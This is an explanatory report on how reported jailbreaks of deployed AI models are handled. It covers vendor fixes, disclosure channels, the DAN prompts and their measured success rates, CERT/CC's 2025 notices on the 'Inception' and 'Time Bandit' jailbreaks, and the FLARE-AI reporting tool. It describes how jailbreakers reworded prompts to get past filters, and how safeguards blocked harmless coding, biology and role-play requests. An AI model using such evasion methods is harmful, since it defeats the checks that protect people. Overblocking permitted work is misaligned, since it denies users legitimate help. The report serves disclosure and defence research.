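# What happens after a jailbreak of a deployed AI model is reported

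## What it means to report and fix a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with things like weapons or malicious software. Vendors, the companies that develop models and offer them to users, have dealt with jailbreaks since the first public chatbots. Reporting a jailbreak resembles reporting a flaw in ordinary software, and most of the vocabulary comes from there. But the two differ in ways that affect what a vendor can do with a report.

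### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and software flaws

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, meaning the attacker is the model's user. In prompt injection, in the sense that matters for reporting, someone else hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described one such flaw in ChatGPT, where an attacker could put commands into an email in tiny or white-on-white text that the AI agent would read but the mailbox's owner would never see.

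People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as Simon Willison, who coined the latter term, complained in a March 2024 post. The blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his definitions. Prompt injection covers attacks that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted instructions, and jailbreaking covers attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison also objected that an earlier NIST report had classified jailbreaks as prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because the user is the victim of a hidden instruction, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one breaking the vendor's rules.

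An ordinary software vulnerability is usually a mistake in code, so a programmer can find the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the attack no longer works. A language model has no such lines to rewrite. The Georgetown research centre CSET explains that data shapes these models, so their flaws are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack that slips commands into a database query. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping the query separate from the user's data. A language model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data, and The Record quotes the agency as saying there is a good chance the problem will never be properly mitigated. The reasoning for jailbreaks is slightly different. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026),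 from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a model learns from examples only approximately where to stop answering, so attackers can always exploit the boundary.

Fixing a jailbreak generally means making it work less often or making the next one harder to find. But vendors can quickly fix flaws in the product around the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way to take over sessions of the company's ChatGPT Agent by combining two conventional security flaws with an attack on the AI itself. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

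### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

An operator might tell a cookery chatbot not to recite its setup instructions, discuss football or give away the endings of films. A phrasing that only gets it to recite the instructions is a narrow jailbreak, because it unlocks one specific blocked behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks everything the operator ruled out, for example with a paragraph that a user can paste in front of any question.

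Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. CNAS counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. According to a document by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the worst kind must draw detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a single domain, such as biological weapons. A technique that works on many requests but draws only vague or patchy answers meets CNAS's definition but not Anthropic's.

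Anthropic has since added a category below narrow, called "minor". It illustrates the category with Claude Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026, withdrew three days later after a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak, and restored on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's safeguards deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests within that margin. Breadth also affects the severity ratings that vendors began to draft in 2026 and whether a vendor thinks a report calls for any change.

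### What a vendor can change

A model first learns to refuse during training, and retraining it is probably the slowest way to fix a reported jailbreak. The vendor has to collect examples of the technique, train the model further and check that its behaviour has not got worse elsewhere, which probably takes weeks rather than days. Google has said that fixing such issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several vendors. Retraining may also make the model refuse users more often, or answer differently on subjects unrelated to the report.

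A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Because it is separate, the vendor can retrain it without changing the model. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order, and says the new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The change also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, responds instead.

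That kind of fallback has been more disruptive in biology. In a later post, Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model. The added computation, however, can be small. Anthropic estimates about 1% extra for a newer design, in which a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

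Monitoring examines records of past conversations and can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single message. A vendor can start searching for a newly reported technique almost at once if it has kept the records, but keeping them reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this change "carries real costs for us with customers".

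Once monitoring has identified an account, the vendor can ban it immediately. A ban removes one user but leaves the technique working for everyone else, so it is more effective against people who are still searching for a jailbreak. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, attacked OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, OpenAI switched off bans for the testers. Late in the testing, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing it. Researchers whose accounts aren't exempt also risk bans, because probing for harmful outputs breaks vendors' usage policies. Some therefore ask for a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to sue or ban those who test within set rules.

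A vendor can also restrict a capability to people it has vetted. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, initially went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A vendor can shorten a list of approved customers quickly, while identity checks for the general public take time to set up. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Until it has better controls on who can request them, Anthropic also intends to block Fable 5 from tasks such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which shuts out legitimate professionals.

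Withdrawing the model is as fast as any of these and the hardest on users. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and announced that day that it was removing access for everybody. People who had never tried a jailbreak went without the model for nearly three weeks.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

All of this assumes that the vendor runs the model on its servers and users reach it through a website or programming interface. One change then applies to everyone at once, while the model's name and interface stay the same. A user who gets an answer on Tuesday and a refusal on Wednesday cannot easily tell whether the vendor added a new classifier or the model's replies just vary.

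The vendor of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The vendor can release a corrected version later, but it cannot replace the copies people already have, and those people can retrain their copies to remove the model's refusals. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, warns that guidance on handling reports now has to account for these uncontrolled versions. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can put a classifier around it, but this protects only that service. NIST notes that some attacks developed on downloadable models also work on closed, hosted ones.

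### How a report reaches the vendor

The simplest way to report a jailbreak is privately, by email, web form or feedback button. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of the 264 vendors it examined provided no disclosure channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's product and found that a user could flag a bad answer but could not describe the method behind it.

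A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules, which may include a non-disclosure agreement. The NCSC and AISI have broadly welcomed bounties for safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also warned that sorting and managing submissions could take considerable work, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

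Another option is to report the jailbreak to a coordination centre, which passes the report to every affected vendor. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Coordination is useful for jailbreaks because one technique often works on several companies' models. Longpre and Appel say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find a flaw either report it to nobody or tell only one developer.

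People can also report a jailbreak publicly. Anyone can post about one on X without permission, but if the post includes the technique, the vendor and would-be abusers learn of it at the same time. Journalists can ask the vendor to respond to a claim on the record, and the vendor may deny it. After a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak.

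Government testers find jailbreaks and report them privately to the vendor, as CAISI and AISI have done with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A government may also hear of a jailbreak from a third party, as happened when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

### Embargoes, quiet fixes and open fixes

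In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. The agreed period before publication is called the embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that under the older norms of software security, it lasted a few months and finders could still warn other affected parties during that time. Non-disclosure agreements can be much stricter. Anthropic's private bounty programme, for example, forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

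The vendor also chooses what to make public. It can make a quiet fix, stopping a reported jailbreak without saying publicly that it changed anything, or an open fix, announcing what it learned and what it did. Anthropic's post of 30 June 2026 is a clear example of an open fix, since Anthropic named Amazon as the finder, described the behaviour, gave a success rate and acknowledged the extra false alarms.

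Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several kinds of weakness that government testers had found and reports that the company patched some of them, but dates none of the fixes. A fix can mean patching a single exploit or restructuring the safeguards to deal with a whole class of weakness, as Anthropic did after one universal jailbreak. An outsider who sees only that a prompt has stopped working cannot tell which kind of fix was made.

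Four questions apply to every case, whatever the model and whoever found the jailbreak:

1. Who picked the report up? It may have been a team at the vendor, a coordination centre, a government or nobody.
2. What did the vendor change? This covers both the layer and the reach of the fix, from one exact technique to a whole class.
3. Whom did the vendor tell? The finder, the users, other vendors and the public can each hear a different amount.
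4. Who tested again? A vendor's word that a jailbreak no longer works is weak evidence until someone else has tried it. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. AISI's work with OpenAI went further, with rounds of attack, repair and renewed attack from May to August 2025. In both cases the testers had the vendor's cooperation.

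## ChatGPT's early jailbreaks, 2022 to 2024: fixes without notice

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, reports that people spread jailbreaks for it on social media from the start. People posted most of these jailbreaks on forums that OpenAI's staff could read, so each post was in effect a public report.

### DAN and its successors

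A 22-year-old college student created the best-known of these jailbreaks. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) gives only his first name, Walker. In December 2022 he posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play a character named DAN, short for "do anything now". Within days, some users found it no longer worked. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes he had found, so they changed the wording until the prompt worked again and numbered the new versions DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February 2023 and went viral. Vice soon reported a DAN 6.0 and a variant with another name.

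OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, and The Washington Post noted that the company tended not to discuss how it dealt with specific flaws. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. An article that Willison excerpted in March 2023 describes researchers setting one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. In April, Fortune (2023) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-4, its newest model, had stronger restrictions than earlier ones. OpenAI was therefore open about working against jailbreaks, but none of these statements linked a specific prompt to a specific change.

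*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN and found that older ones succeeded less often, while the newest worked in all 200 attempts. According to the paper, OpenAI had learned to recognise the older patterns and started to ban them. That explanation is plausible, but users were also improving the prompt, so the older versions may have been weaker from the beginning.

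### How long the prompts circulated

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. People had shared the prompts between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly by how users had tagged them. They then compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks and grouped near-copies, which gave 131 families.

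About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the 11 larger families. The family around the original DAN prompt circulated for 276 days, from 8 January to 11 October 2023, and Shen and colleagues think it may have disappeared because OpenAI kept patching against it. Five prompts in the collection succeeded more than 95% of the time on the March 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The oldest had been online for over 240 days.

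These durations only measure how long people kept posting a prompt, which they might do after it had stopped working. They also miss some early activity, since Walker's post appeared weeks before the earliest DAN prompt in the data. Three people who checked the labels on a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly, but Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), who reused the collection for *JailbreaksOverTime*, called its labels inaccurate and redid them by hand.

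Most of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once, but 28 worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and kept supplying replacements. One Discord user refined 36 jailbreaks over 250 days. Some Discord users asked each other not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

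### The same prompts on later versions

OpenAI gave developers access to dated versions of its models, so researchers could give the March and June versions the same prompt and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), with 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. They used the jailbreak with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website where users rated such prompts, and read every response themselves to decide whether it was a direct answer.

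With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in its March version and 31% in its June version. GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%, which could be chance. The researchers also asked the questions without a jailbreak, and GPT-4 fell from 21% to 5% while GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-4 had therefore become more reluctant in general, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had acted against this jailbreak in particular. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer. Most jailbreakers were using GPT-3.5, which barely improved, judging by one of the websites in Shen and colleagues' collection, where about nine in ten jailbreaks targeted that model.

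Shen and colleagues followed GPT-3.5 for longer and with many more prompts. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 large families, plus 129 from smaller ones. With the 55 from the large families, they asked 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policy prohibited, such as malware and fraud, five times each. The table gives the share of attempts that produced an answer.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | 55 common jailbreaks, average | Best of the 55 | 129 rarer jailbreaks, average |
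|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

(The figures without a jailbreak are high because the model readily answered questions on some of the topics, such as political lobbying and legal advice.)

The jailbreaks worked about as well in June as in March, which fits what Chen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. By November most of the jailbreaks had stopped working, though the model was as willing as before to answer the same questions when asked directly. Shen and colleagues then attached harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 makes, to the failed prompts, and the model still refused. It was apparently reacting to the text of the jailbreak, whatever the question. The researchers concluded that OpenAI may have added an "undisclosed safeguard".

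The safeguard was easy to get around. When the researchers altered 1%, 5% and 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7% respectively. They usually needed fewer than ten attempts to beat a prompt's original rate. Three of the rarer jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested the same three versions and found a smaller decline in the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks, from 77.2% to 66.1% and then 51.3%. Prompts that its method wrote afresh for each version stayed above 80% on all three. Both studies found that old prompts were becoming less effective while new ones still worked, but their results differ widely on how much had changed by November.

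*JailbreakRadar* (2024) reran a set of attacks every two weeks. From 16 February 2024, all but one of them did worse against GPT-3.5, apparently because OpenAI had switched the name "GPT-3.5" to a newer dated version of the model. Results for GPT-4 were steadier. *JailbreakRadar* notes that such updates often include safety improvements "without release notes". It also suggests that small later fluctuations might mean OpenAI was still adjusting GPT-3.5, but normal variation in a model's replies could produce the same pattern.

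Nobody appears to have repeated either Chen and colleagues' or Shen and colleagues' measurement in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 jailbreak methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models and found that success was generally lower on newer ones. But it compared different models instead of following one service through its updates, so its results can't show when a vendor fixed a jailbreak.

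Huang and colleagues' work helps explain why earlier studies disagree. They took 330 responses with no obvious refusal, had people label which ones really answered the harmful question, and ran eight existing scoring methods on them. The methods agreed with the human labels between 29% and 81% of the time. *JailbreakRadar*'s method did worst, because it tended to count any cooperative-sounding reply as a success. Huang and colleagues' version of Shen and colleagues' method recognised none of the real successes. The original had recorded plenty, so the difference may be due to the use of a different model as the judge. It's safer to compare two dates within one study than rates from different studies.

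### How an outsider can detect a quiet fix

The basic method is to run a jailbreak before and after the suspected fix, with the same questions and settings, enough times to average out ordinary variation in the replies. The tester also needs to try reworded versions of the jailbreak to distinguish a block on one piece of text from a fix for the whole technique.

Suppose a researcher runs a known prompt 50 times in May and gets a forbidden answer in 40 of the runs. In June the same prompt succeeds in 5 of 50. Over the same period, reworded versions go from 30 successes in 50 to 28. (These numbers are invented.)

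| | Before | After | Fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 70 points | fall of 56 to 84 |
| Reworded versions | 30 of 50 (60%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 points | fall of 23 to rise of 15 |

The interval shows how far chance might have moved the result. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the usual approximation is the difference between the rates plus or minus 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). For the original wording, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/50 + 0.09/50), or about 14 percentage points either way.

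The 70-point fall is far too large to be luck, but chance could easily explain the 4-point fall. The two falls differ by 66 points, with an interval of roughly 42 to 90, so the original wording did lose more than the reworded versions. Something now blocks the original wording but not the method. With only 50 runs, the researcher can't rule out that the reworded versions also got somewhat worse. If all the runs used a single question, the result may not hold for other questions.

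Asking the same questions without the jailbreak also helps show what the vendor changed. If the model now refuses those more often too, as GPT-4 did in June 2023, the vendor has probably made it more cautious in general. If only the jailbreak fails, as with GPT-3.5 that November, the change is more specific.

All this requires someone to have tested the right prompt beforehand. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to watch for unexpected changes. The researchers send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to various tokens (words or pieces of words) as the first in its reply. These probabilities vary between requests, so the researchers average ten samples from each of two periods and measure the gap between the averages. They then shuffle the samples between the periods many times and count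 how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. If it almost never is, they conclude that something has changed.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The team watched 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 36 likely changes across six of those providers. The method's reach is limited because only 23% of the services the team could access through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

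### What these tests cannot show

Chauvin and colleagues mention new jailbreaks as one reason a provider might modify a model, but new hardware or a cheaper compressed version can also shift the probabilities, and their method does not distinguish between these causes. It would probably also miss a safety classifier added in front of an unchanged model, because a classifier would have no reason to block the letter "x". If a jailbreak stopped working while the probabilities stayed the same, that would suggest a separate filter but not prove there was one.

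The November 2023 safeguard shows how hard it is to tell which layer a safeguard is in. A filter that recognised popular jailbreaks would refuse to add 1 and 1 if the question came with one of them, but so might a model trained on those jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues tried OpenAI's public moderation tool on the March version, and it cut the average success rate by about 9 points. The November version cut the rate by 58 points, so that tool alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

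It's harder still to show that a report caused a change. DAN stopped working within days of Walker's post, but if OpenAI was updating the model every week, any prompt that stopped working would have done so within days of some update. OpenAI's own attacking chatbots might also have found the same weakness independently.

Outsiders learned little about what happened after jailbreaks were reported privately. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but by the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, which made the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged them. Another recipient, the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, was investigating its own jailbreak listings. Digital Trends' *Researchers just unlocked ChatGPT* (2024) reported that researchers in Singapore had also contacted the chatbot providers about their jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues' paper first appeared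 in August 2023 and the stricter GPT-3.5 followed in November, but their measurements can't show whether OpenAI had acted on the paper.

### Arguments for and against quiet fixes

The main argument for a quiet fix is that attackers learn less from it, which is also why some software companies patch silently. If OpenAI had announced in November 2023 that it was recognising popular jailbreaks by their text, users would have known to reword them. Without an announcement, a user whose prompt failed had to work out whether OpenAI had blocked it, retrained the model or done nothing, and many casual users probably gave up.

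Fixing a jailbreak without notice may also protect other vendors' customers. The most effective of the ChatGPT jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested also succeeded more than 90% of the time on four models from other developers. Announcing a fix for one of those jailbreaks would have drawn attention to an attack that still worked on other developers' models.

But fixing jailbreaks without notice doesn't seem to have held determined attackers back for long. DAN's users noticed within days when prompts stopped working, and they shared replacements that worked. A vendor can also announce a fix without revealing what triggers it, and Anthropic's 2026 notice about Fable 5's retrained classifier at least included a success rate that the public could check.

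Quiet fixes also cause problems for people who aren't attacking the model. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed in many other ways between March and June 2023. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because it had started adding formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, its code had improved. The share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and its responses to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140, with less explanation of why it was refusing. Nobody outside OpenAI, including developers whose programs broke in June, could tell whether work on jailbreaks had caused any of this. Researchers who had published results in the spring could not count on reproducing them.

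Blocking prompts by their wording can also block harmless ones. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary role-playing prompts, so a filter for jailbreaks might well refuse some role-playing prompts too. Someone writing a game would then get a refusal with no indication that a new safeguard had caused it.

The case for silence looks weak when a jailbreak has already spread widely on Reddit, because attackers have the prompt and will soon notice that it has stopped working. It's stronger for a technique that someone has reported privately, at least until the fix is in place and other vendors have been warned.

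Even then, outsiders have reason to want to learn about a fix eventually, because fixes become less effective over time. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and found that the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own judgments kept that share to about 0.3%, although the researchers assumed that attackers weren't deliberately trying to evade it. If a vendor fixes a jailbreak once and tells nobody, people outside the company can't notice when the fix stops working.

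## The CERT/CC notice of April 2025: two jailbreaks that affected many vendors

Outsiders could only guess when OpenAI learned of the early ChatGPT jailbreaks and whether it acted on any particular report. Some of this information becomes public when a report goes through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, because the centre publishes notices about the flaws it handles. On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC, which is sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published a notice about two jailbreaks, one of which worked on chatbots from eight companies. The notice shows when CERT/CC contacted most of the vendors but is much vaguer about how they responded.

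### How CERT/CC handles a report

The finder of a flaw reports it through a form, and CERT/CC tries to verify the report before deciding whether to take the case. It sometimes declines valid reports because the flaw isn't serious enough or the staff don't have time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendors and sets a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt to reach them. It helps the vendors develop and test a fix where necessary, and warns other companies whose products depend on the vendors' products. It usually sends the vendors and the finder a draft of the notice for comment one or two weeks before publication. If a vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder and can publish anyway.

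The 45-day limit dates from 2000, when *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported that it would apply whether or not patches were ready. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation. But when flaws are kept secret until a fix exists, the people who find them often feel they have to publish to force vendors to act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if fixing it means changing a technical standard.

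CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its website, but the finder can publish independently at any time. This gives finders much more freedom than the non-disclosure agreements of private bug bounties do. Vendors can add statements to a notice, and CERT/CC posts them even when they contradict its own assessment.

### The two jailbreaks and the vendors' replies

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits David Kuszmar with reporting a jailbreak he named "Inception", which got past the safeguards of all eight services. It credits Jacob Liddle with reporting another, which worked on all of them except Meta's. Both use ordinary conversation and could get the services to help with weapons, drugs, phishing emails and malware.

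CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but it was more worried that almost exactly the same wording worked on so many models. This is what "systemic" means in the notice, and a jailbreak can be systemic in this sense without being universal.

The table gives each vendor's entry in the notice. All the dates are in 2025.

| Vendor (service) | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days until publication | Status for "Inception" | Status for Liddle's jailbreak | Statement in the entry |
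|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Unknown | 27 March: a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability |
| Google (Gemini) | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
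| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

"Unknown" probably means only that the vendor hadn't answered. It doesn't mean that CERT/CC doubted whether the jailbreaks worked, since the main text of the notice lists all of these services as affected.

X had 17 days' warning instead of the usual 45. CERT/CC gave no reason in its notice, but it may have struggled to find the right contact or learned late that the jailbreaks worked on Grok. The notice is also unclear about whether anyone contacted Microsoft.

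The notice's "Solution" section is a single sentence saying that various affected vendors had provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". It doesn't name the vendors or describe the changes, and it doesn't tell readers how to install a patch or protect themselves, as an ordinary software notice would. It's also hard to reconcile with the vendor entries, where the only statement is from DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its protections but didn't claim to have fixed anything.

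### The earlier notice about ChatGPT

A notice from three months earlier, about a ChatGPT jailbreak known as "Time Bandit", suggests how this could have happened. Kuszmar found the jailbreak in November 2024. He tried to contact OpenAI directly, and heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the company referred him to Bugcrowd, an outside platform for vulnerability reports. According to SC Media, he eventually reported it through VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for handling cases.

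CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days later. The notice quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust. But OpenAI's entry on the same page reads "We have not received a statement from the vendor."

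The spokesperson's words had evidently reached CERT/CC some other way, and nobody had filled in the entry. The same could have happened with several vendors in April. An empty entry is therefore weak evidence that a vendor ignored the report, but readers can't tell from it whether the vendor fixed the problem or did nothing.

The January notice is more informative in other ways. It says that OpenAI "mitigated" the jailbreak, and it describes CERT/CC's own tests. ChatGPT removed the testers' prompt with a warning that it broke the usage policies, then answered it anyway, several times in a row. This suggests that a separate filter recognised the request but didn't stop the model from replying. Such a filter might be easier to fix than the model itself. The April notice doesn't describe any comparable testing, so it isn't clear whether CERT/CC tried the two jailbreaks on all eight services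 or relied partly on what the finders told it.

### DeepSeek's argument

DeepSeek was the only vendor whose entry included a reply. The example it received apparently contained text that looked like the model's "internal parameters" and "system prompt", the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. DeepSeek said it had discussed the matter internally and determined that the model had made this text up, so no real information had leaked. It concluded that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack", which uses a particular context to get around restrictions, rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability".

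DeepSeek's claim that nothing leaked is plausible, because language models often invent such details and DeepSeek could compare the text with its real settings, which outsiders couldn't easily do. But CERT/CC's notice describes a way around the safeguards, not a leak, and DeepSeek accepted that this happened when it called the method a "traditional jailbreak". "Not affected" is therefore the wrong answer to whether the jailbreak worked, though it would be a fair answer to a question about leaked data.

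Whether the weakness is architectural is harder to settle. CERT/CC reasoned that if nearly the same wording works on many models, the weakness must be systemic. The shared wording is good evidence against a mistake peculiar to one company, but it doesn't identify the cause. The models may share the weakness because none of them reliably separates instructions from other text, as the NCSC says of language models in general. In that case, "architectural" would be a reasonable word for it. Or the vendors may have used similar kinds of examples to teach their models to refuse, which left similar gaps. In that case, DeepSeek would be right that the architecture wasn't the cause. One test would be to change how the same model is trained to refuse and see whether the jailbreak still worked. Neither DeepSeek nor CERT/CC described such an experiment.

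DeepSeek didn't need to settle this before acting, because a safety classifier might block the jailbreak whatever its cause. But if a company's security team handles only "vulnerabilities" and doesn't count jailbreaks among them, the usual deadlines and public advisories may not apply. DeepSeek didn't say what its improvements would be or when it would make them. Changes to its own chatbot also wouldn't reach downloaded copies of its open-weight models.

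### Whether anyone tested the models again

heise online reports that journalists at BleepingComputer, a security news site, independently tested the January jailbreak and got ChatGPT to write a guide to making malware. It also reports that the technique still worked after OpenAI had replied. OpenAI may have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it, which would still fit the word "mitigated". It may also have made further changes later. CERT/CC reissued the notice's data file on 27 July 2026, but its account of the fix had not changed since January 2025.

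There appears to be no published retest of the two April jailbreaks. The Hacker News (2025) described both techniques the week after the notice, but coverage alone doesn't show whether the services had changed. On 14 July 2026, in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) wrote that his exploits had worked on nearly all major language models, and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. This is the finder's own account and can't replace an independent test of the vendors' fixes.

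A retest would have been fairly easy in April 2025. Nearly the same wording worked on all eight services, so one set of prompts and rewordings could have tested them all. It's now too late to learn much about those fixes because the vendors have released newer models. If the old prompts fail on those models, general improvements could be the reason.

This is also a gap in CERT/CC's procedure when it deals with hosted models. CERT/CC can help vendors test a fix before publication, but it has no standard step for retesting afterwards. This matters less with ordinary software, because researchers can usually keep the old version and compare it with the patched one at any time. When a vendor changes a hosted chatbot, outsiders generally lose access to the old version and can't make that comparison.

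### FLARE-AI

The people who found the 2025 jailbreaks reported them to CERT/CC, but many AI researchers have never heard of it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The study found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect those competitors too.

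In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimated that filling in forms to report a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. In response, they built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that prepares one report for many recipients, and announced its release on 1 July 2026.

The tool begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
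- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool directs the person to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case. Someone reporting a jailbreak would normally say that a malicious person could use it, and would then see questions about misuse. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

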